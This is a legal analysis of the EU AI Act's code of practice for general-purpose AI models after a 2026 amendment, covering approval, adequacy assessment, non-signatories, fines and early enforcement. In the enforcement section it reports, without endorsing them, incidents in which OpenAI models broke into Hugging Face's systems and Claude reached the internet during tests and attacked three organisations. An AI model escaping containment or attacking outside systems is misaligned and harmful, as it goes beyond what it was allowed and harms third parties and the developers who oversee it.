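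However, the repeal concerned approved codes, and the second step doesn't show that their effect would have been limited too. If approval had bound every provider, an approved code would have had a very large legal effect, so the argument works only if approval would not have bound them all. The Parliament and the Council seem to have assumed that it would not, but they gave no reasons.

The third step is more convincing for general-purpose AI models than for labelling. A single authority supervises the providers of those models, whereas national authorities could disagree about what following a labelling code proves.

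The amendment also reduces the labelling problem by making the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. This should cover many of the best-known chatbots. Companies that build on another company's model mostly remain under national supervision, as do most businesses that only use AI systems.

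A provider that had hoped for the security of a binding approval act might wonder whether it can trust an assessment alone. The right to rely on a code comes from Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which the amendment did not change. Recital 41 is also reassuring on this point, but a recital cannot create a right.

### What a 2026 recital can prove about the 2024 text

Recital 41 gives some support to the reliance reading, under which approval would have made the code a recognised means of proof without binding anyone who had not signed. The Parliament and the Council would probably not have emphasised the limited effect of codes if they had thought the Commission could impose one on a whole industry.

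The different reasons given for removing the three powers suggest that the legislature thought providers were already free to decline a code. The European Parliament and Council of the EU mention more flexibility for providers as a benefit of removing the template, as the Commission had done, but do not mention it for the power to approve codes. If approval could have forced 40 measures on companies that had refused them, removing that power would have given those companies much more flexibility than removing the template.

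Recital 41 is compatible with the binding reading but does not make it likely. The recital treats all three powers as ways to adopt "harmonised conditions". The template would have been compulsory for providers of high-risk systems, so perhaps an approved code would have been compulsory as well. But an implementing act can harmonise how authorities treat a code without obliging companies to follow it.

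The recital is limited evidence, in either direction, of what the old Article 56(6) meant. A court interpreting that provision would look mainly at its wording, context and purpose, and at how the legislature drafted it before 2024. A later legislature's opinion of what a law used to mean does not bind the courts. Also, the Parliament that adopted the amendment was elected in June 2024, after its predecessor had voted on the AI Act.

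The recital's drafters were justifying a repeal, so they had a reason to make the power look unimportant. They did not define or even mention "general validity". The 2024 provisions on alternative adequate means are better evidence, because they were part of the same law as the approval power and concern providers that stay outside a code.

Another part of the amendment lets the AI Office turn voluntary promises into duties, in much clearer wording than "general validity". Under the new Article 75b, a company under investigation over an AI system that the AI Office supervises can offer commitments. The AI Office may then "make those commitments binding on the operator concerned", and can fine the company if it breaks them. The decision binds only the company that made the offer. Because this wording also dates from 2026, it is weak evidence of what the drafters intended in 2024.

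### Who decides whether a code is adequate

Until July 2026, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed codes together. The Commission now decides alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission, so the change mainly affects the Board, whose role is now advisory.

The amendment does not define "utmost account". EU telecoms law uses the same expression, and in Case C-28/15 (2016) the Court of Justice considered a national regulator's duty to take utmost account of a Commission recommendation. The Court held that the regulator should in principle follow the recommendation, but could depart from it if the regulator considered it unsuitable and gave reasons. By analogy, the Commission could reject the Board's opinion on a code, but would need a serious reason to do so.

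The new Article 56(6) does not expressly require the Commission to explain such a disagreement. By contrast, if a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement, the AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, with reasons if it decides not to act. The general duty of EU institutions to give reasons may partly fill this gap. Even so, a government that disagrees with the Commission about a code cannot insist on a formal reply or a deadline.

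Member states would have had more power over an approval act. If 15 governments had opposed a code, their simple majority in the committee that votes on implementing acts could have stopped the Commission from adopting the act after the first vote. Today the same governments can try to obtain a negative opinion from the Board, but the Commission can still find the code adequate, and providers can then rely on it.

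In practice governments have lost less than this comparison suggests, because the Commission never submitted an approval act for them to vote on. Their influence over the 2025 code came from the Board's separate assessment. If the Board had called the code inadequate, the Commission would have struggled to present the result as a joint endorsement, and the old text did not settle whose view prevailed. The amendment weakens this influence. The new paragraph also obliges the Commission to publish only its own assessment, so a dissenting opinion from the Board might receive little attention.

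The Board also has an advisory role in the other two areas where the Commission lost its power to adopt implementing acts, which are labelling codes and guidance on monitoring plans. The Commission had proposed to assess labelling codes under the same procedure, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, but had proposed no such duty for its guidance on monitoring plans. The Council of the EU later wanted the Board to assess labelling codes jointly with the Commission. The final law requires the Commission to take utmost account of the Board's opinion in both areas. Governments that shared France's concern therefore have a right to be consulted through the Board, which is much weaker than a vote that can block a decision.

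Member states still vote on common rules, which can create binding requirements, but they have only an advisory role in choosing a code. This division of powers is defensible if the code remains voluntary. It is less satisfactory if the code becomes the standard by which the Commission judges everyone.

The new paragraph is inconsistent about who must monitor whether codes achieve their objectives. Its first sentence assigns this to the Commission and the Board, but its second assigns it to the Commission alone, with the Board as adviser. If the two bodies disagreed about how well a code was working, each could claim that the law gave it a say. But only the Commission's finding on adequacy can lead to common rules, so its view would probably prevail.

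The amendment contains no transitional rule for codes assessed before July 2026. The August 2025 finding should remain valid, since nothing in the amendment cancels it. The result would also have been the same under the new procedure, because the Commission and the Board agreed that the code was adequate.

### The leftover word "approved"

None of the amendment's 43 changes to the AI Act affects the three articles that still refer to approved codes. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers that neither adhere to "an approved code of practice" nor comply with a harmonised standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Article 89(1) lets the AI Office monitor providers, including whether they adhere to approved codes.

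If "approved" still means approved by implementing act, no code qualifies or ever can. A company that signed the whole code would then be in the same position as Meta, which signed none of it. Because neither would adhere to an approved code and no harmonised standard exists, both would have to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. The signatory could present the code as its alternative means, so the practical damage might be small. But the law would no longer distinguish between following a code and finding another way to comply, and the purpose of the sentence is to make that distinction.

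"Approved" is better read as "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 supports this reading, because the Parliament and the Council expected providers to rely on codes that had passed the assessment. They also wrote that codes need not be "approved by an implementing act", which leaves room for approval in another form. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives a provision some effect to one that gives it none.

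The other articles probably still say "approved" because nobody adjusted them when the approval power was removed. One could object that Article 56(6) says the Commission shall "assess" codes, and lawyers normally expect different words to have different meanings. The legislature could easily have replaced "approved", and a recital cannot do this on its behalf. This objection would be persuasive if "approved" could still refer to something else, but it cannot now that the approval power has gone.

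This does not prove that "approved" already meant "assessed as adequate" in 2024, because the Act then had a separate step called approval, and the word could naturally refer to that. The amendment removed that step, which changed the context in which a court would read the word. One can therefore consistently read "approved" as "assessed as adequate" today and still use the old text as evidence that providers could have stayed outside a code approved by implementing act.

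The choice of reading matters to signatories. If the Commission later found the code inadequate, the code would no longer count as approved, and signatories would have to show compliance in some other way. The choice makes no difference to non-signatories, who must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance on either reading.

Recital 41 also wrongly cites Article 54(2), alongside Article 53(4), as a basis for the right to rely on codes. Article 54 deals with the authorised representatives that providers from outside the EU must appoint, and its second paragraph has nothing to do with codes. The legislature almost certainly meant Article 55(2), the matching provision for models with systemic risk. The mistake already appears in the later text from the Council of the EU and remains in the Official Journal.

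The mistake has no legal consequences, because Article 55(2) allows reliance on codes whatever a recital says. The EU could fix it with a short published correction. But whoever checked the text missed a plain error in the sentence right after the phrase "approved by an implementing act", which is a reason for caution about the argument based on that phrase and any others that depend on the recital's exact wording.

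### Common rules under Article 56(9)

The Commission can still bind non-signatories through Article 56(9), which lets it adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It may do so by implementing act if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate after assessing it under Article 56(6).

The Commission can no longer adopt common rules on the ground that the code was late, because the experts finished it in time. It could still adopt them if it found the code inadequate, but so far it has found the code adequate. It cannot adopt them merely because it wants stricter measures or because an important company has refused to sign, since the assessment concerns whether the code covers the legal duties.

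A later assessment could have a different result if companies develop models with dangers that the Safety and Security chapter does not address, or if experience shows that a signatory can follow every measure and still overlook a serious risk. The code would then arguably no longer cover the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Repeated breaches by signatories would be a weaker reason for that conclusion, because the fault might lie with the companies rather than the code.

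A later finding is less certain to be in time. A provider that wanted to avoid common rules could cite recital 117 of the 2024 Act, which describes both situations as arising "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable". On that reading, the Commission permanently lost the power when it found the first code adequate.

The wording of Article 56(9) weighs against this reading. The date applies to the failure to finalise a code, while the condition about inadequacy is in a separate clause with no date. Article 56(6) also requires regular monitoring after a code is in use, which would achieve little if the Commission could do nothing about a code that had stopped working. The better view is that a later negative assessment would be enough, although a company could contest it in court.

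To reverse its finding that the code is adequate, the Commission would have to explain what had changed since August 2025 and take utmost account of the Board's opinion. It would then need to get its draft rules through the committee of member states, under the same examination procedure that would have applied to an approval act. If the Commission declared the code inadequate only to gain the power to regulate, a provider could argue that the Commission had misused the procedure.

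Common rules would apply to non-signatories because they would specify duties that every provider already has. The non-signatory that tests its model for dangerous capabilities only with its own staff can currently argue that its methods satisfy Article 55. If common rules laid down particular test protocols, both it and the signatories would have to use them, whatever the code provided.

Article 55(2) lets providers demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance if they do not follow a code or a harmonised standard. Common rules are neither, so this option is not an alternative to them. Article 41 allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing, but it expressly lets providers use other solutions that are at least equivalent. Article 56(9), which covers common rules, contains no such exception. Common rules would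 also be a poor replacement for a failed code if providers could decline them.

The Commission would still be using an implementing act, so it could make the duties in Articles 53 and 55 more precise but could not add new ones. A general duty to use external evaluators would therefore face the same objection as under the binding reading of approval. But the Commission would have more control over the text, because it would draft the common rules itself instead of accepting measures written by outside experts, and could leave out a measure that seemed to go beyond the Act.

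## What providers that declined to sign must do

A provider that has not signed the code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that has. It must persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate, and it can expect more questions than a signatory. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel answers and impose fines. Yet the companies that seem closest to a formal investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI, both signed the whole code.

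### Who has signed and who has not

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories. In September 2026 the position was as follows:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
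| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and the other well-known Chinese developers |

The Commission confirms that xAI, which makes the Grok models, must prove by means other than the code that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The Commission also warns that new signatories may take a while to appear.

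Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Meta also said it shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to a Reuters article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. There is no sign that Meta has since changed its position. In May 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) still described it as the most prominent company outside the code.

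Meta's objection about scope is a coherent reason not to sign, because a non-signatory can leave out a measure that goes beyond the Act without legal disadvantage. Its objection about uncertainty is weaker, because not signing probably makes its position less certain. A signatory knows which measures the Commission has found adequate, while Meta has to propose its own and wait for the Commission's opinion.

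It is harder to tell whether the Chinese developers declined to sign, since a company can be missing from the list without having made a decision. The Act applies to them whenever they place a model on the EU market, and Fortune (2026) named DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office would monitor. Many of them release their models openly. According to the European Commission, this may exempt them from appointing a representative in the EU and from the two documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

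The Commission can fine a provider with no staff or assets in Europe, but it may struggle to collect the money. It can also order the provider to withdraw a model, but this achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Proving compliance by other means

A company should first check whether it is a provider. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most businesses that fine-tune an existing model use far less than that and don't need to consider the code.

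For those that are providers, the Act does not define "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines and its guidance on signing describe what it expects from a non-signatory:

1. **Notify.** A provider whose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or that learns it will, must tell the Commission within two weeks. Signatories have the same duty. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the Article 55 duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.
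2. **Report.** The provider tells the AI Office what measures it has put in place.
3. **Explain.** It argues that these measures meet its duties under the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares them with the measures in the code.
4. **Keep answering.** The AI Office may send more requests for information, and more requests for access to the model, than it sends to signatories. It will typically want more detail as well, including about changes to the model after release.

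Take again the company that tests its systemic-risk model only with its own staff. Part of its gap analysis might look like this:

| Duty in the Act | Measure in the code | What the company does | What it needs to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect copyright reservations | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt | Checks websites against a register of rightsholders' objections | The register catches the objections that robots.txt would have revealed |
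| Evaluate the model to the state of the art | Use independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Tests in-house | Its testers find the same dangers and can report bad news freely, or the Act does not require outsiders |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Divide four kinds of risk responsibility | Gives them all to one safety department | Somebody outside the department still checks its work |

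In the second row, the company can argue either that its testing is as good as the code's, which is a question of evidence, or that the code demands more than Article 55 does, which is a question of law. Meta's public objection suggests that it would often use the legal argument. The Commission denies that the code adds duties, so this argument could end up in court.

The Act does not require a gap analysis. The Commission's guidelines offer it only as an example, and they are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company could organise its explanation around the Act's duties without mentioning the code, but this would be risky because officials who know the code well would probably compare the company's measures with it anyway.

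The Act also leaves the burden of proof somewhat unclear. Article 53(4) puts it on the non-signatory, which "shall demonstrate" that its means are adequate. But the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the law intentionally or negligently. A company with good practices but poor paperwork might therefore fail to demonstrate compliance without having breached any of the four duties in Article 53(1). The Commission could argue that this failure is itself an infringement. The wording supports that reading, but a heavy fine on that basis alone would be hard to defend as proportionate.

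The Commission justifies questioning non-signatories more closely on the grounds that it knows less about how they comply. On that reasoning, a non-signatory that volunteers a thorough account of its methods should get fewer questions than one that sends a short letter.

The AI Office also promised signatories, but not other providers, some leniency during the first year of the new duties. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission now enforces the duties in full against both groups.

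### The Commission's powers since August 2026

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it may turn to its formal powers if these are not enough. The current text of those powers is in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Commission's online edition of the Act.

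Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for mistakes and omissions.

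Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check compliance if the company's answers to its questions were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can request access to the source code. A non-signatory that refuses to hire external evaluators may therefore have its model tested by evaluators the Commission chooses.

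Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". The power to request compliance does not mention Article 55, so if the Commission thinks that a company manages its risks badly, it cannot use that power to request a better process. It has to evaluate the model first or pursue the infringement through a fine.

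A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission may make them binding by decision and close the matter. This lets a non-signatory settle on particular measures without accepting the whole code, but unlike a signatory, which can leave the code at any time, it cannot withdraw from the binding decision. It is less clear what happens if the company breaks such a commitment, because Article 101 punishes failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a commitment the company itself offered does not quite fit those words.

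Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine, so a company that complies fully with Article 55 but ignores information requests faces the same maximum as one that neglects safety. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin made a similar point in The Next Web, noting that refusing a request "is finable on its own". Christoph gives a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such cap.

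### A fine on a turnover of €150 billion

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €150 billion, the cap is €4.5 billion, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. Turnover includes all the company's business worldwide, such as advertising or cloud services, not only AI.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the cap stays at €15 million however small the company is. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined 75% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which should prevent this in all but extreme cases. Still, a small non-signatory has more reason to fear the maximum than a large one.

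When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as commitments made in a code of practice or under Article 93(3). The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine.

Commitments made under the code would usually lower a fine. Suppose two companies report a serious incident three weeks late. One has signed the code and normally follows a reporting procedure, which failed this time. The other has no procedure. The Commission could reasonably fine the signatory less because its breach looks like an accident. But if the signatory had ignored its own procedure for a year, its signature would count against it, because it had promised to follow a specific measure and could hardly claim not to have known what good practice was.

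A provider that did not sign cannot get credit for commitments under a code when the Commission sets a fine. It can still point to its own safety measures as evidence that the breach was less serious, or offer commitments under Article 93(3). The Commission cannot increase the fine merely because the provider declined to sign, since declining is lawful.

### Four companies compared

Four hypothetical companies have each placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market since August 2025. The first signed the whole code, and the second signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did. The third signed nothing but has its own detailed safety framework. The fourth signed nothing and has no framework. The middle rows of the table show what an approval act would have meant for each company if general validity had made the code optional proof of compliance (reliance), the standard for judging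 other methods (yardstick) or compulsory for everyone (binding).

| | Full signatory | Partial signatory | Non-signatory with its own framework | Non-signatory without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No approval act (until July 2026)** | Could rely on the code for all its duties | Could rely on the code for Article 55, but needed other proof for Article 53 | Needed other proof for both articles | Needed other proof and had little to offer; probably in breach of Article 55 |
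| **Approval, reliance reading** | No new duties, but more secure proof | No new duties, but more secure proof for Article 55 | No new duties | No new duties; probably still in breach |
| **Approval, yardstick reading** | No new duties | Transparency and copyright measures about as good as the code's | A framework about as good as the code | Would have had to build something about as good as the code |
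| **Approval, binding reading** | Could not have escaped the measures by withdrawing | Would have had to follow the two chapters it declined | Would have had to change its methods wherever they differed from the code | Would have had to adopt every measure |
| **Since the repeal** | Relies on the code, and the Commission checks that it keeps to it | Relies on the code for Article 55 only | Must justify its framework and can expect more questions | Has the same duties and is the most exposed to fines |

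The repeal changed nothing for any of the four companies, because the Commission had never approved the code. The start of enforcement six days later mattered much more, especially to the fourth company.

Article 55 does not use the word "framework", so the fourth company is not automatically in breach. Its engineers may test carefully but write little down. However, the article requires providers to document their adversarial testing, and a company with no written process will struggle to convince the Commission that it assesses risks systematically.

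The company's quickest remedy would be to adopt the code's measures without signing, which anyone can do. A gap analysis would then show no gaps. The company would miss the formal benefits of adherence, but it could drop a measure later without breaking a commitment. The third company has a harder choice. If its framework is better than the code in some respects and weaker in others, it must decide whether to defend the differences or remove them.

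### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office's first cases arose from incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

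In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Borak mentions incidents involving Meta's models as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The Commission's list of companies that had signed any part of the code had only 22 names, so at least nine recipients were not on it, and the Commission is evidently questioning both signatories and non-signatories.

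In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). External evaluation deserves particular attention from non-signatories because Article 55 does not clearly require external evaluators. The Commission's requests do not make them compulsory, but a company that uses none now has to explain why.

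OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

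Any investigation would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some lawyers argue that this covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

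The Commission has a reasonable argument if the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on the market, because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the models were new and unreleased, the Act's exemption for pre-release testing and development is a serious obstacle. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is hard to classify as such testing because the company never meant to test its model on outsiders.

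The dispute matters to non-signatories because the exemption protects them too. A signatory might have promised in the code to manage development risks that the Act does not cover. If it broke that promise, the Commission could point this out but could fine the company only for violating the law.

### Does the code bind in practice?

The code puts pressure on companies that haven't signed it, but so far they can resist. It influences them most through the Commission's suggestion that non-signatories compare themselves with it. A company that has to explain every difference will often find it easier to match the code. The result is close to general validity on the yardstick reading, and the Commission achieved it through guidance, without approving the code.

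The Commission also treats the code rather like legislation. In its October 2026 report on who is responsible for risk within a company, it interprets Commitment 8 by looking at its wording, context and purpose and at general principles of EU law. The report's summary describes what the measures require of "providers", without limiting this to signatories. That wording may mean little, since it comes from a summary, and careful interpretation is useful for voluntary promises too. But a non-signatory that wants to know what the Commission considers good practice would be unwise to ignore the report.

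Signatories also have a say in how the code works in practice. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. If the taskforce's interpretations later become the standard for judging other methods of compliance, providers that declined to sign will have had little influence on that standard.

Meta has now gone more than a year without signing the code, and the Commission has not publicly penalised it. Christoph expected the AI Office's treatment of non-signatories to show whether signing was worthwhile. The requests of August 2026 do not settle this, because both signatories and non-signatories received them and their contents are mostly secret. The best test would be a Commission decision accepting or rejecting a non-signatory's alternative means of complying with the Act, but none appears to be public yet.

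Companies that signed the code still face scrutiny and have not always cooperated fully. The EU sought access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson told reporters during that time that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. Those powers come from the Act and apply equally to companies that did not sign the code.

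The AI Office's limited resources also reduce the pressure on non-signatories. Before enforcement began, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune reported that 38 more people would join. The office has to supervise dozens of companies, some with far more lawyers than it has technical experts. If officials are too busy to ask non-signatories the extra questions, declining to sign is less of a burden than the guidance suggests. Reports from outside the office can partly make up for this. The Commission has opened one channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model and want to report infringements.

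A smaller company that cannot afford to defend a different approach will therefore probably follow the code whether or not it signs, while a large developer with its own safety staff can afford to defend one.

### What a harmonised standard would change

A harmonised standard would give non-signatories a better option than the code, because meeting it would create a presumption of conformity, which signatories do not have today. A non-signatory that tests in-house currently has to persuade the Commission that its testing is adequate. If a standard accepted in-house testing under certain conditions, and the company met them, the Commission would have to show that the company had nevertheless breached the Act.

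Meta could use a standard without signing the code. Standards are also voluntary, so it could instead reject the standard and continue to defend its own methods.

The presumption would apply only to the duties that the standard covers. A standard on model evaluation would not cover copyright duties, so a provider might follow a standard for one duty, the code for another and its own method for a third.

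Signatories might have to adapt too. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published". Read strictly, this means a signatory could no longer use the code as proof for the duties a standard covers once that standard is published. But the article's last sentence requires alternative means of compliance only from providers that follow neither a code nor a standard, which suggests that signatories could keep relying on the code. The code would most likely lose its special status for those duties but remain useful as evidence. The drafters of a standard would probably borrow a good deal from it.

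The Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose AI models, so none of this is imminent. The 2026 amendment requires it to request standards without undue delay, but only for high-risk AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Work on those standards has been so slow that the Commission's original proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to whether the standards were ready.
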